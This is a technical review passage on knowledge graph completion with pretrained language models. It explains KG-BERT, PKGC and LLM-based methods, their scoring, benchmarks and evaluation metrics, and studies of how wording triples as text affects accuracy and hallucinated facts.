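# Completing knowledge graphs with language models: KG-BERT, its successors and the problem of hallucinated facts

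## The task: finding the facts a knowledge graph lacks

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which the nodes are entities, such as people, companies, places or word senses, and the links are named relations between them. Each fact is a triple of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), or (h, r, t). *KG-BERT* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2020) gives the example (Steve Jobs, founded, Apple Inc.), in which a link labelled "founded" runs from the node for Jobs to the node for the company. The direction matters, since (Apple Inc., founded, Steve Jobs) is a different triple, and a false one. Search engines, question-answering systems and recommender systems use knowledge graphs. Freebase, Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO hold general facts, while WordNet holds English word senses and the relations between them.

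No knowledge graph is complete. In 2013 Freebase held about 1.2 billion triples on more than 80 million entities, according to Bordes, Usunier and colleagues in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. Yet over 70% of the people in it had no recorded birthplace and over 99% had no recorded ethnicity, according to Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2020) in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction*. Every person has a birthplace, so each missing birthplace is a true triple that the graph lacks. Some facts are missing because written sources leave out what readers take for granted. Socher, Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*, point out that nobody needs a document to conclude that a newly discovered species of monkey has legs. New people, companies and films also keep appearing, and each enters a graph with few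 links or none.

Knowledge graph completion means finding true triples that a graph lacks. Methods can extract them from outside text or infer them from triples already in the graph. For example, if a graph records the city where someone was born and the country that contains the city, the person's nationality is a fair guess. Since KG-BERT, which scores triples written out as text, researchers have also used what language models learn from general text, but this brings the risk of hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact. Research continues, and *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (2026) cites at least four other completion methods from the same year.

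### Three tasks

Researchers test completion methods on three tasks.

**Triple classification** is the task of deciding whether a given triple is true or false. A model scores the triple and labels it true if the score reaches a threshold. Socher and colleagues set a separate threshold for each relation, using triples held back from training. They made false test triples by replacing an entity in a true triple with another that had appeared in the same position elsewhere. A false version of (Pablo Picasso, nationality, Spain) could therefore be (Pablo Picasso, nationality, United States) but not (Pablo Picasso, nationality, Van Gogh), which a model could reject just by telling countries from painters. Half the test triples are true, so random guessing is about 50% accurate.

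**Link prediction** is the task of finding the missing entity in (h, r, ?) or (?, r, t), such as (Steve Jobs, founded, ?). The usual method is to put every entity in the graph into the gap, score each resulting triple and rank the entities by score.

**Relation prediction** is the task of finding which relation links two given entities, as in (Steve Jobs, ?, Apple Inc.). The candidates are the graph's relations, which are far fewer than its entities. FB15k, an extract from Freebase, has 1,345 relations and 14,951 entities.

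Link prediction dominates the literature, and it is also the task where the cost of scoring weighs most.

### How an embedding model scores a triple

Before language models, the standard tool was the embedding model, which learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and relation from the graph alone. A scoring function then combines the three vectors of a triple into a single score. Higher scores mean more plausible triples.

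TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced, treats a relation as a step through space. Adding the relation's vector to the head's vector should land near the tail's vector:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The double bars stand for the length of the vector inside them, so a perfect landing scores 0 and a miss scores below 0. DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014) in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products:

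f(h, r, t) = ⟨h, r, t⟩ = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

In an invented example, each vector has two numbers: Steve Jobs is (1, 2), founded is (3, −1), Apple Inc. is (4, 1) and IBM is (2, 2). For TransE, Jobs plus founded gives (4, 1), which is Apple's position, so the true triple scores 0. IBM differs from that position by 2 in the first number and 1 in the second. If length is the sum of the absolute differences, IBM scores −3. DistMult gives Apple 1·3·4 + 2·(−1)·1 = 10 and IBM 1·3·2 + 2·(−1)·2 = 2. Both models rank Apple first. Real vectors are longer; Bordes and colleagues used 50 numbers on FB15k.

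Training starts with random vectors. For each true triple, the program makes a negative triple, one presumed false, by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity. It then shifts the vectors so that the true triple scores higher than the negative one by at least a set margin. After millions of such shifts, entities with similar links end up with similar vectors, which lets the model give a high score to a triple absent from the graph.

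Each formula has a known weakness. If Jobs founded both Apple and NeXT, TransE has to place both companies near the same point, although they may have little else in common. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on a version of FB15k with 401 relations. When one head had many correct tails, TransE ranked the right tail in its top ten 17.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for DistMult. DistMult's weakness is that multiplication ignores order, so the reversed triple (Apple Inc., founded, Steve Jobs) also scores 10 in the example, while TransE gives it −8. Later models fixed much of this. RotatE, for example, treats a relation as a rotation, which can represent both relations that hold in either direction and relations that do not.

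None of these repairs helps with an entity that was absent from the training data. An embedding model stores its entity vectors in a table with one row per entity and learns them from the training triples. A company founded after training has no row, or at best a row of random numbers, so neither h + r − t nor the DistMult product is meaningful for it. The model cannot use the company's name either, because the formulas do not include names. Every score would stay the same if Apple Inc. were relabeled "entity 5071" throughout.

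In *KEPLER*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019) call tests that reuse the training entities transductive and tests on new entities inductive, and they note that conventional embedding models can handle only transductive tests. Yet even WN18RR, a standard transductive test drawn from WordNet, has 212 test entities that never occur in training. By Rossi and colleagues' count, this means about 6.7% of the test facts cannot reasonably be predicted.

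Text can help fill in missing facts. In 2013, Socher and colleagues built each entity's vector by averaging the vectors of the words in its name, so that a fact about homo sapiens could carry over to homo erectus through the shared word. But averaging captures the meaning of a name only crudely, and the meaning of a description even more so. Pretrained language models capture both much better.

### Pretrained language models

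A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text before it is adapted to a particular task. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes some of the content of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, with weights that depend on the context. The vector for "Apple" is therefore different near "Cupertino" than near "orchard".

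Pretraining needs no hand-made labels because the text already contains the answers. The network predicts a hidden word, and its parameters are adjusted when it is wrong. Predicting the hidden word in "Steve Jobs founded ___" takes some grammar and some knowledge of Steve Jobs, so a network trained on enough text learns facts along with the language.

Google released BERT in 2018 after training it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training program selects 15% of the tokens in a passage, hides most of them, and has the network predict the originals from the words on both sides. It also trains the network to judge whether one passage follows another. BERT turns a text into vectors that a small added layer can use to classify the text, for example as true or false, but it has no natural way to write a sentence.

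Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a specific task. The developer starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones, adds an output layer that suits the task, and continues training on labelled examples, usually with much less data than pretraining used. For triple classification, the examples would be triples written as text, each labelled true or false. All the parameters may change a little, but the model keeps most of what it learned from general text.

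OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA models are pretrained to predict the next token from the tokens before it, and they generate text of any length by repeating that prediction. The larger models, with billions of parameters, are called large language models (LLMs). After further training they follow instructions, so a user can ask them which company Steve Jobs founded.

In knowledge graph completion, BERT scores complete triples, so searching for a missing entity means scoring one triple for every entity in the graph. An LLM can generate the missing entity directly, but nothing ensures that its answer matches an entity in the graph. Developers can also fine-tune LLMs to classify triples, so the difference comes more from convention and training than from ability.

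### Measuring a ranking

A link prediction test hides one entity of a known true triple, has the model rank all candidates for the gap, and records the hidden entity's rank. Each test triple yields two ranks, one with the tail hidden and one with the head hidden.

A naive count would be unfair whenever a question has several right answers. Rossi and colleagues give the case of (Barack Obama, parent, ?), where the graph's relation runs from parent to child and the test expects Natasha Obama. A model that ranks her sister Malia first has made no mistake, yet Natasha drops to second place. Filtered ranking, which Bordes and colleagues proposed, removes every other answer that the graph already lists as true before counting:

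filtered rank = 1 + the number of entities e that score higher than the right answer and for which (h, r, e) is not in the graph

The filter removes other true answers from the ranking only if they appear in the graph, meaning the training, validation and test triples together. TransE's average rank on FB15k was 243 without the filter and 125 with it. A correct answer missing from the graph still counts as an error. This follows the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is absent from the graph as false.

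Three measures summarise the ranks. Mean rank is their average, and lower is better. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, which lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better. Hits@k is the share of right answers in the top k. Suppose a model gives the right answers to three test facts the ranks 1, 4 and 20:

- Mean rank = (1 + 4 + 20) / 3 = 8.3
- MRR = (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 0.433
- Hits@1 = 1/3, since only the first fact has its answer on top
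- Hits@10 = 2/3, since the answer ranked 20 falls outside the top ten

If the third rank were 2,000 instead of 20, the mean rank would jump to 668, MRR would slip to 0.417, and neither Hits figure would change. Researchers have come to prefer MRR because a few very bad answers can greatly increase the mean rank even when most answers are good. For example, on Wikidata5M, a graph of about 4.6 million entities, Wang and colleagues found that TransE ranked the right answer in its top ten 39.2% of the time but had a mean rank of 109,370.

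The evaluation also needs a rule for tied scores. If it ranks the correct entity first among those with the same score, a model that gives every entity the same score gets a perfect result. Ranking the correct entity at the average or a random position within the tie avoids this.

### The test graphs

Nearly all published comparisons use a handful of extracts from larger graphs.

| Graph | Drawn from | Entities | Relations | Training triples | Test triples | Usual task |
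|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | WordNet | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 3,134 | Link prediction |
| FB15k-237 | Freebase | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 20,466 | Link prediction |
| YAGO3-10 | YAGO3 | 123,182 | 37 | 1,079,040 | 5,000 | Link prediction |
| Wikidata5M | Wikidata | 4,594,485 | 822 | 20,614,279 | 5,133 | Link prediction |
| WN11 | WordNet | 38,696 | 11 | 112,581 | 10,544 | Triple classification |
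| FB13 | Freebase | 75,043 | 13 | 316,232 | 23,733 | Triple classification |

The test counts for WN11 and FB13 include only the true triples; each test set also contains an equal number of false ones. FB13 contains facts about people. Its makers left six relations out of the test, including birthplace, the usual example of a gap in Freebase, because these relations were too hard to infer from the rest of the graph.

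WN18RR and FB15k-237 were built to replace WN18 and FB15k, on which a high score is little evidence that a model can complete a knowledge graph. Both older sets contained pairs of inverse relations, so a test triple such as (feline, hyponym, cat) often had its reverse, (cat, hypernym, feline), in the training data. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) tested a simple program that only looked for such reversals. It reached an MRR of 0.963 on WN18, better than every neural model in their comparison. On FB15k-237, from which Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen had removed the inverse relations, the same program scored 0.010. It still scored 0.35 on WN18RR, which Dettmers and colleagues built to repair WN18, because some relations that hold in both directions, such as "similar to", remain in the data.

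The repaired sets are still small, and results on small graphs can mislead. In *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) ran four embedding models on FB15k-237 and on two far larger extracts from Freebase. On FB15k-237 all four had MRRs of 0.23 or 0.24. On one of the large sets, MRRs ranged from 0.67 for TransE to 0.80 for RotatE. ComplEx came last on FB15k-237 but second on this larger set. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 on FB15k-237 is therefore weak evidence about which method would do better on a graph of realistic size.

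Wikidata5M comes closer to that size. It pairs each entity with the opening section of its Wikipedia article, which suits models that read text, and it has a second, inductive split whose test entities never occur in training. Its test set is small because ranking every entity for both ends of just 5,133 triples takes about 47 billion scores, compared with about 257 million for WN18RR. An embedding model can compute that many because each score takes only a little arithmetic on stored vectors, but this is impractical for a language model that has to read every candidate triple.

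## Writing a triple as text

A language model takes text as input, so each triple has to be put into words before the model can score it. The graph supplies only a name for each entity, a label for each relation and sometimes a short description, and methods differ in how much of this text they use and how they join it. KG-BERT and its first successors put the names and the relation label side by side, which produces strings unlike ordinary sentences. In *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that such strings leave much of a model's knowledge unused, and they blamed poor wording for part of the weak results of early methods. Their own model, PKGC, takes sentences as input instead. For LLMs, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, introduced KG-LLM, which writes triples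 as questions and unfinished sentences.

### One triple in several wordings

The table shows the triple (Lebron James, member of sports team, Lakers) in each form. A slash stands for BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a piece of text, and a diamond stands for a trainable vector.

| Wording | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Names with separators (KG-BERT) | Lebron James / member of sports team / Lakers |
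| Names plus descriptions | Lebron James: American basketball player / member of sports team / Lakers: American professional basketball team |
| Sentence template | Lebron James plays for Lakers. |
| Template with soft prompts (PKGC) | ◆ Lebron James ◆ plays for ◆ Lakers ◆. |
| Yes/no question (KG-LLM) | Is this true: Lebron James member of sports team Lakers? |
| Unfinished sentence (KG-LLM) | Lebron James member of sports team |

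The KG-LLM question is clumsy because the format inserts the relation label unchanged, which gives good English for "founded" but not for labels that aren't verbs. To ask for a missing head, KG-LLM starts the question with "What/Who/When/Where/Why", since one format must cover people, places and dates. For relation prediction, it lists the relations as options, which is easy with the 37 relations of YAGO3-10 but unwieldy with the 822 of Wikidata5M. When the prompt is an unfinished sentence, the model must also have learned what sort of ending to supply. When Yao and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a person's name followed by "has gender", it continued with "issues". After fine-tuning, it answered "male".

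### What each wording costs

Names alone are short and always available, but they can be ambiguous. "Cat" has several senses in WordNet, and a title can look like an ordinary phrase. Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl (2022), in *WDV*, used a fine-tuned language model to turn about 7,600 Wikidata triples into sentences, then paid crowd workers to judge about 1,400 of them. The workers gave "Eve Towards the Light is 268 centimetres high" a median fluency score of 2 out of 5. The sentence is correct, since *Eve Towards the Light* is a painting, but a reader can't tell that from the sentence alone.

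A description would have cleared this up, but many entities have none, and new entities are the most likely to lack one. Other descriptions are too long. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens because it has learned vectors for only 512 input positions, and KG-BERT has to fit both entities and the relation into that space. Two Wikidata5M descriptions together can exceed this limit. The usual remedy is to cut the text, which may remove the fact that matters. A tighter limit also saves time, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation in self-attention. Recent LLMs accept far longer inputs, so for them long descriptions mainly add expense and running time. A description may also contain the answer, which makes a test easier than it looks.

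A template replaces an unclear label with a clear phrase, but somebody has to write one for every relation. Lv and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for graphs with 62 and 93 relations. *DrKGC* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-o1 instead. Given a relation's name, a description and a few sample triples, the model writes a question with a blank for the known entity. It writes these questions only once per graph, with separate ones for missing heads and missing tails.

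The most damaging mistake is to reverse the direction of the relation. The Wikidata triple (Decius, child, Hostilian) means that the Roman emperor Decius had a son called Hostilian, but the model that Amaral and colleagues used wrote "Decius is a child of Hostilian". The sentence is good English, with a median fluency of 4, and 40% of raters accepted it as having the same meaning as the triple. Amaral and colleagues suggest changing the label to "has child". Anyone who misreads "child" while writing a template will repeat the error in the text for every triple that uses the relation.

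### How PKGC words and classifies a triple

PKGC puts the two names into the relation's template, "[X] plays for [Y].", to form what Lv and colleagues call the triple prompt. They then insert soft prompts, which are vectors that occupy word positions but don't correspond to any word. Each relation has its own set, and training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network. A template with two names has up to six places for them, and the best setting used one vector in each. For 93 relations and the 1,024-number word vectors of RoBERTa-Large, the pretrained model they chose, this adds about 570,000 numbers to a network of some 355 million.

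Next comes the support prompt, which adds what the graph knows about the two entities. It takes one of two forms:

- A definition, as in "Lebron James: American basketball player."
- An attribute, as in "The sport number of Lebron James is 23." If an entity has several attributes, the program picks one at random.

If the graph has neither, PKGC leaves the support prompt out.

The model reads both prompts as one passage, with a special token at the front. After the last layer, the vector **c** at that token summarises the passage, and an added layer **W** turns it into two scores:

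s = softmax(**Wc**)

Softmax converts two numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If the layer gave 1 for "false" and 3 for "true", the shares would be 0.12 and 0.88, and PKGC would classify the triple as true. Training uses 30 negative triples for each true one. Half of the negatives contain a random wrong entity, and the other half contain a wrong entity that TuckER, an embedding model, ranks highly. The classifier therefore has to tell true triples from plausible false ones.

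Lv and colleagues tested PKGC on two graphs. FB15K-237-N is FB15k-237 without some relations that make prediction artificially easy, and Wiki27K is an extract from Wikidata. Annotators checked that the negative test triples were false. The figures are triple-classification accuracy in percent.

| Model | FB15K-237-N | Wiki27K |
|---|---|---|
| KG-BERT | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| PKGC, templates without soft prompts | 80.5 | 87.1 |
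| PKGC with soft prompts | 81.4 | 87.8 |
| PKGC with soft prompts and attributes | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| PKGC with soft prompts and definitions | 84.4 | 90.0 |

Soft prompts added 0.9 points on FB15K-237-N, about 18 of its 2,048 test triples. Randomly chosen attributes added nothing. Definitions added 3 points, so information about the entities helped more than the soft prompts did.

The 7.8-point gap between KG-BERT and plain templates is harder to interpret, because PKGC also trains on harder negatives and uses RoBERTa-Large, a larger network than the one in KG-BERT. Size seems to matter little here, since PKGC still reached 80.9 with BERT-base. With RoBERTa-base its score fell to 77.0, so changing the pretrained model at the same size affected the result more than definitions did. Lv and colleagues did not compare a version that changes only the wording, so it is unknown how much of the gap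 comes from the templates and how much from the harder negatives. On a version of FB15K-237-N whose negative test triples are themselves hard, KG-BERT scored 57.6 and PKGC with definitions scored 66.9, where guessing gives 50.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Structure and Semantics* (Cui, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. Its classifier, GenVer, gives BERT the triple and a sentence that another model generated from it, and one version omits the sentence. On four test sets drawn from FB15k, adding the sentence raised accuracy by 6.2, 1.8, 0.03 and 2.5 points. The gain depended on how the generator was trained. When a fixed rule picked the example sentences, adding the generated sentence did not improve accuracy on average and lowered it by 2 points on one set. Even the better generator often changed the triple's meaning. For example, it turned MC Hammer's Grammy nomination into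 a win and added a category and a ceremony. GenVer still classified that triple correctly, so an accurate classifier does not prove that the generated sentences are faithful.

In *OMNIA*, Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026) asked the LLM Mistral-7B to judge candidate triples, once as raw triples and once as sentences. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted triples that are true with the share of true triples that are accepted. In half the tests, the prompt also included similar triples from the graph.

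| Graph | Sentence alone | Triple alone | Sentence with similar triples | Triple with similar triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M (from Wikidata) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| WN18RR | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Socio-Economic (built by an LLM) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Sentences work better than triples on CoDEx-M but clearly worse on WN18RR, where entities have names such as "pistacia.n.01" that identify an exact word sense. Mistral-7B rejected a false triple that put the pistachio genus in the plant family Theophrastaceae, but accepted the same claim written as "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". On the three public graphs, adding similar triples usually helped more than choosing the better wording.

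When simply asked to turn triples into sentences, the LLM changed the meaning of 38 out of 500, because it tended to turn false triples into plausible statements. A checker that reads such a sentence may then approve a false triple. Ieng and colleagues removed all 38 errors with a prompt that told the model to convert each triple as it stood, whether or not it was valid.

A good template helps more on some graphs than on others. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with and without the questions GPT-o1 wrote. Without them, Hits@1 fell by about 1% in relative terms on WN18RR and FB15k-237, but by 6% on PharmKG and 14% on PrimeKG, both biomedical graphs. Biomedical relation labels are often terse and technical, so spelling them out as questions probably helps more on these graphs.

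Other researchers let a program find the wording. *Soft Reasoning Paths for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025) credits a 2023 model, CSProm-KG, with bringing prompt tuning to the task, although PKGC had used trainable vectors a year earlier. Baci, Friedrichs and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Chain of Thoughts Prompts for Predicting Entities, Relations, and Even Literals*, instead search for the words of the prompt and leave the LLM unchanged. Their program, RALP, proposes a prompt, scores it on fewer than 30 examples, uses the scores so far to choose a promising next candidate, and keeps the best. On a small graph of countries and regions, it chose a prompt that begins "You are a geography expert." The prompt then in effect defines each relation, much as a person writing templates would, by explaining that "locatedin" asks for a continent or region and "neighbor" for bordering countries.

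The LLM Qwen2.5-32B reached a perfect MRR of 1.000 on one of the Countries graphs with this method. This is weak evidence that the method would work on larger graphs, since these facts surely appeared in the LLM's pretraining text and a big graph is hard to fit into a prompt. Baci and colleagues also found the LLM sensitive to notation. When they asked which entities satisfied an "either/or" description, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones averaged 0.98 in a notation close to English and 0.78 in logical symbols.

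LLMs still have trouble with the direction of a relation. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) tests whether models can name the relation between two dictionary definitions in both directions. For hypernymy, the relation between a kind and its broader category, the models were right in both directions for 22% of pairs and in only one direction for 39%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt did not help.

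Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models sentences and asked them to choose between a relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. Adding a definition of each relation raised some scores and lowered others. In their own example, the answer key conflicts with the definition. The key gives "child" for the relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels, but the prompt defines "child" as meaning that the subject *has* the object as a child, which would make "father" correct. Without definitions, Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3% in both directions on one of the two datasets, far worse than guessing. A model that consistently read the labels the opposite way from the answer key would also score very low, so these scores may partly reflect a difference in how the labels are read.

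Format also matters when the prompt contains part of a graph. In *KG-LLM-Bench*, Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on prompts with 200 triples each, using five different formats in turn. The choice of format changed overall accuracy by up to 17.5 points, and no format was best for every model. A plain list of triples took about 2,600 tokens and did nearly as well as the best format on average. JSON-LD, a web standard for linked data, took about 13,500 tokens and did worst.

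Wording therefore still matters for the open models in these tests, though the better wording depends on the graph and the model. None of the tests of single-triple wording covers the strongest LLMs of 2026, which may well cope better with clumsy grammar. Unclear labels are a separate problem. A model can work out from history that Decius was the father, but if two people appear in no text, it can't tell from "child" which one is the parent unless someone defines the label.

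## Training a classifier on written triples: KG-BERT

Once a triple is in words, judging it becomes a text classification problem, like sorting customer reviews into positive and negative. Yao and colleagues released KG-BERT in 2019 and believed it was the first method to judge whole triples with a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned BERT to read the head, relation and tail as one text and output the probability that the triple is true. Researchers call such a model a cross-encoder, because the words of each part can affect how the network represents the words of the others. In a description of Steve Jobs, for example, the words that matter for "founded" differ from those that matter for "is citizen of". Most earlier models that used text gave the description one fixed vector for both relations.

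### From a triple to a score

KG-BERT joins the three texts of a triple, adding BERT's classification token at the front and its separator token after each text. It represents each token as the sum of three vectors, one for the word or piece of a word, one for its position in the sequence, and one for its segment. BERT has only two segment vectors because its pretraining compares two passages, so KG-BERT uses one for both entities and the other for the relation.

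| Part of the input | Segment vector |
|---|---|
| Classification token, "Steve Jobs", separator | A |
| "founded", separator | B |
| "Apple Inc.", separator | A |

KG-BERT distinguishes the head of a triple from its tail only by position. Without the position vectors, the network would receive the same collection of tokens for "Steve Jobs founded Apple Inc." and "Apple Inc. founded Steve Jobs."

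The sequence passes through the 12 layers of BERT-Base, the smaller of Google's two main versions of BERT. As in PKGC, the final vector of the classification token at the front, **C**, represents the whole triple, using 768 numbers. Yao and colleagues plotted the attention weights for a WordNet triple that links "twenty dollar bill" to its broader category, "note". The classification token had higher attention weights on "paper" and "money" in the definitions than on "united" and "states". This single training example illustrates the mechanism but proves little about how the model decides in general.

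The only new part is a weight matrix **W** with 2 rows and 768 columns, or 1,536 numbers, on top of a network of about 110 million. Multiplying it by **C** gives two raw outputs, which become two scores:

(s₀, s₁) = softmax(**CW**ᵀ)

Here s₀ is the probability that the triple is true and s₁ the probability that it is false. For link prediction, the program ranks the candidates by s₀.

The formula in the KG-BERT paper uses a sigmoid instead of the softmax shown above, although the paper also states that the two scores add up to 1. A sigmoid maps each number to the range from 0 to 1 separately, so the results need not add up to 1. It would turn raw outputs of 2 and 0.5 into 0.88 and 0.62, while softmax turns them into 0.82 and 0.18. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion with Pre-trained Language Models*, rebuilt KG-BERT and wrote softmax for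 this step, which is almost certainly what the original computes. The slip is minor because, with two outputs, softmax gives the same result as a sigmoid of their difference.

### Training on true and false triples

KG-BERT creates negative triples by random replacement, as embedding models do, and discards any that are known to be true. For triple classification, Yao and colleagues made one negative triple per true triple to keep the two classes balanced. For link prediction, they tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 negatives per true triple and found that 5 worked best.

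Random replacement limits what the model can learn. Most of the negatives are absurd, such as (Steve Jobs, founded, Lake Geneva), and a model can reject them with little information about Steve Jobs. Replacement also changes only one end of a triple, so the negatives hardly ever include reversed triples such as (Apple Inc., founded, Steve Jobs), and the model gets almost no training in rejecting them.

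Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up a penalty for every triple:

L = −Σ [y ln s₀ + (1 − y) ln s₁]

The label y is 1 for a true triple and 0 for a negative one, so only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each triple. Suppose the model gives a true triple a score s₀ of 0.9 and a false triple a score of 0.6. The true triple adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the false one adds −ln(1 − 0.6) = 0.916, for a total of about 1.02. Confident errors add far more, and a false triple scored 0.99 would add 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw outputs is proportional to the error, which is 0.1 for the true triple and 0.6 for the false one, so the false triple's gradient is six times as large.

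KG-BERT trains in batches of 32 triples, with three passes through the training set for triple classification and five for link prediction. The larger BERT model gave no general improvement in preliminary tests and was more sensitive to hyperparameters.

This loss does not compare triples with one another. A true triple scored 0.95 adds little to the loss, even if a false rival scores 0.96. That hardly matters for triple classification, but in link prediction the false rival would rank first.

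### A separate version for relations

To predict a relation, KG-BERT reads only the texts of the two entities. Its final layer has one row for each of the graph's R relations, instead of two rows for true and false, and softmax gives the relations probabilities that sum to 1. Yao and colleagues also tried putting each relation between the two entities and scoring the resulting triples, using random wrong relations as negatives, but found that this worked less well.

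On FB15k, which has 1,345 relations, this layer has just over a million weights. The loss for each training triple is −ln of the share that goes to its relation, so a share of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36. Training needs no negative triples because raising the right relation's share automatically lowers the others. The model also predicts a relation in one pass through BERT, however many relations the graph has. However, two relations can hold between the same pair of entities, and the model then receives conflicting targets for identical input.

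### Results on true-or-false questions and relations

KG-BERT did best at triple classification, the task it was built around. The figures are percent accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of true and false triples, though real lists of candidate facts are rarely so balanced.

| Model | WN11 | FB13 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 75.9 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| NTN (2013) | 86.2 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
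| DistMult-HRS, the best earlier average | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| DKRL with BERT | 87.3 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
| KG-BERT | 93.5 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| KG-LLaMA2-13B | 96.6 | 90.7 | 93.7 |

Over ten runs, the standard deviation of KG-BERT's accuracy was below 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the gains. KG-BERT beat the best earlier model by 4.6 points on WN11, but by only 0.4 on FB13, where the best earlier model was one that Socher and colleagues had published six years before. Yao and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger on WN11 because WordNet, a graph about words, is closer to what BERT learns from text.

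The DKRL row comes from the later KG-LLM paper, in which Yao and colleagues combined BERT with an older embedding model that builds each entity's vector from its description. The combination did no better than models without BERT, and on FB13 it did clearly worse than most of them. This is decent evidence that KG-BERT's advantage comes from reading the three parts of a triple together and not just from BERT's knowledge of language. The last row, from the same paper, is a fine-tuned LLM with 13 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as KG-BERT. It scored 3.1 points higher than KG-BERT on WN11 and 0.3 points higher on FB13.

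KG-BERT also needs few training examples. With 5% of the FB13 training triples, about 16,000, it reached 88.1% accuracy, which is more than TransE reached with all of them but less than NTN's 90.0%. With 10% of the WN11 triples it reached 87.0%. Lv and colleagues later found a similar advantage in their own classifier, PKGC, whose accuracy fell only slightly as they cut the training set, while that of two embedding models fell much more.

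Yao and colleagues suggest that KG-BERT performs well partly because BERT was pretrained to judge whether one passage follows another, which resembles judging whether the parts of a triple belong together. Later evidence partly fits this explanation, since RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, dropped that task, and PKGC did worse with RoBERTa-base than with BERT-base. But Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's training text, which consisted mainly of Wikipedia and so contained more facts. No test has separated the two explanations.

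On relation prediction, the two-entity version ranked the right relation first for 96.0% of the FB15k test triples, compared with 95.7% for the best earlier model. But FB15k is an easy test because of its inverse relations. On YAGO3-10, Yao and colleagues later measured 68.2% for KG-BERT and 70.3% for a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

### Link prediction: a good average rank but few answers at the top

Link prediction gave a more mixed result.

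| Model | WN18RR mean rank | WN18RR Hits@10 | FB15k-237 mean rank | FB15k-237 Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 2,365 | 50.5 | 223 | 47.4 |
| ConvE | 5,277 | 48.0 | 246 | 49.1 |
| RotatE | 3,340 | 57.1 | 177 | 53.3 |
| KG-BERT | 97 | 52.4 | 153 | 42.0 |

KG-BERT's mean rank on WN18RR was about 34 times better than RotatE's, but RotatE ranked more correct answers in the top ten. On FB15k-237, KG-BERT had the best mean rank in the table and the worst Hits@10.

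A model can have a better mean rank than another but a lower Hits@10. Suppose two models answer ten questions. The first ranks the right answer 2nd six times and 8,000th four times, for a mean rank of 3,201 and a Hits@10 of 60%. The second ranks it 2nd five times and 190th five times, for a mean rank of 96 and a Hits@10 of 50%. Hits@10 doesn't measure how far outside the top ten an answer falls.

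Embedding models rank some answers that badly on WN18RR partly because about 6.7% of the test facts have entities that never occur in training. If a model with no information about an entity places the right answer halfway down the list of 40,943 entities on average, these facts alone add nearly 1,400 to its mean rank. KG-BERT can read the definition of an unseen word, so it rarely ranks the right answer that low.

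It is less certain why KG-BERT so often ranks the right answer near the top but not first. Yao and colleagues blame the lack of explicit graph structure. In their account, the meaning of the words keeps the right answer from ranking very low, but the model doesn't use the links around an entity to pick out its neighbours. Kim and colleagues agree that it learns too little about the relations and add that it is misled by similar wording. Their example is the question (take a breather, derivationally related form, ?), whose answer is "breathing time". KG-BERT ranked "snorkel breather" first, "breath" second and "breathing time" 22nd, while TransE ranked "breathing time" 9th and RotatE ranked it 11th.

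A rank of 22 among 40,943 entities barely affects the mean rank but counts as a miss in Hits@10. The random negatives used in training probably also lower Hits@10, because a model can reject absurd triples without learning the difference between "breath" and "breathing time". KG-BERT's low accuracy on the hard negatives of Lv and colleagues supports this explanation.

### How often does KG-BERT rank the right answer first?

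The original paper gives no Hits@1 for link prediction, and later papers report different values for it. The published values for WN18RR are 4.1%, 9.5% and 11.0%.

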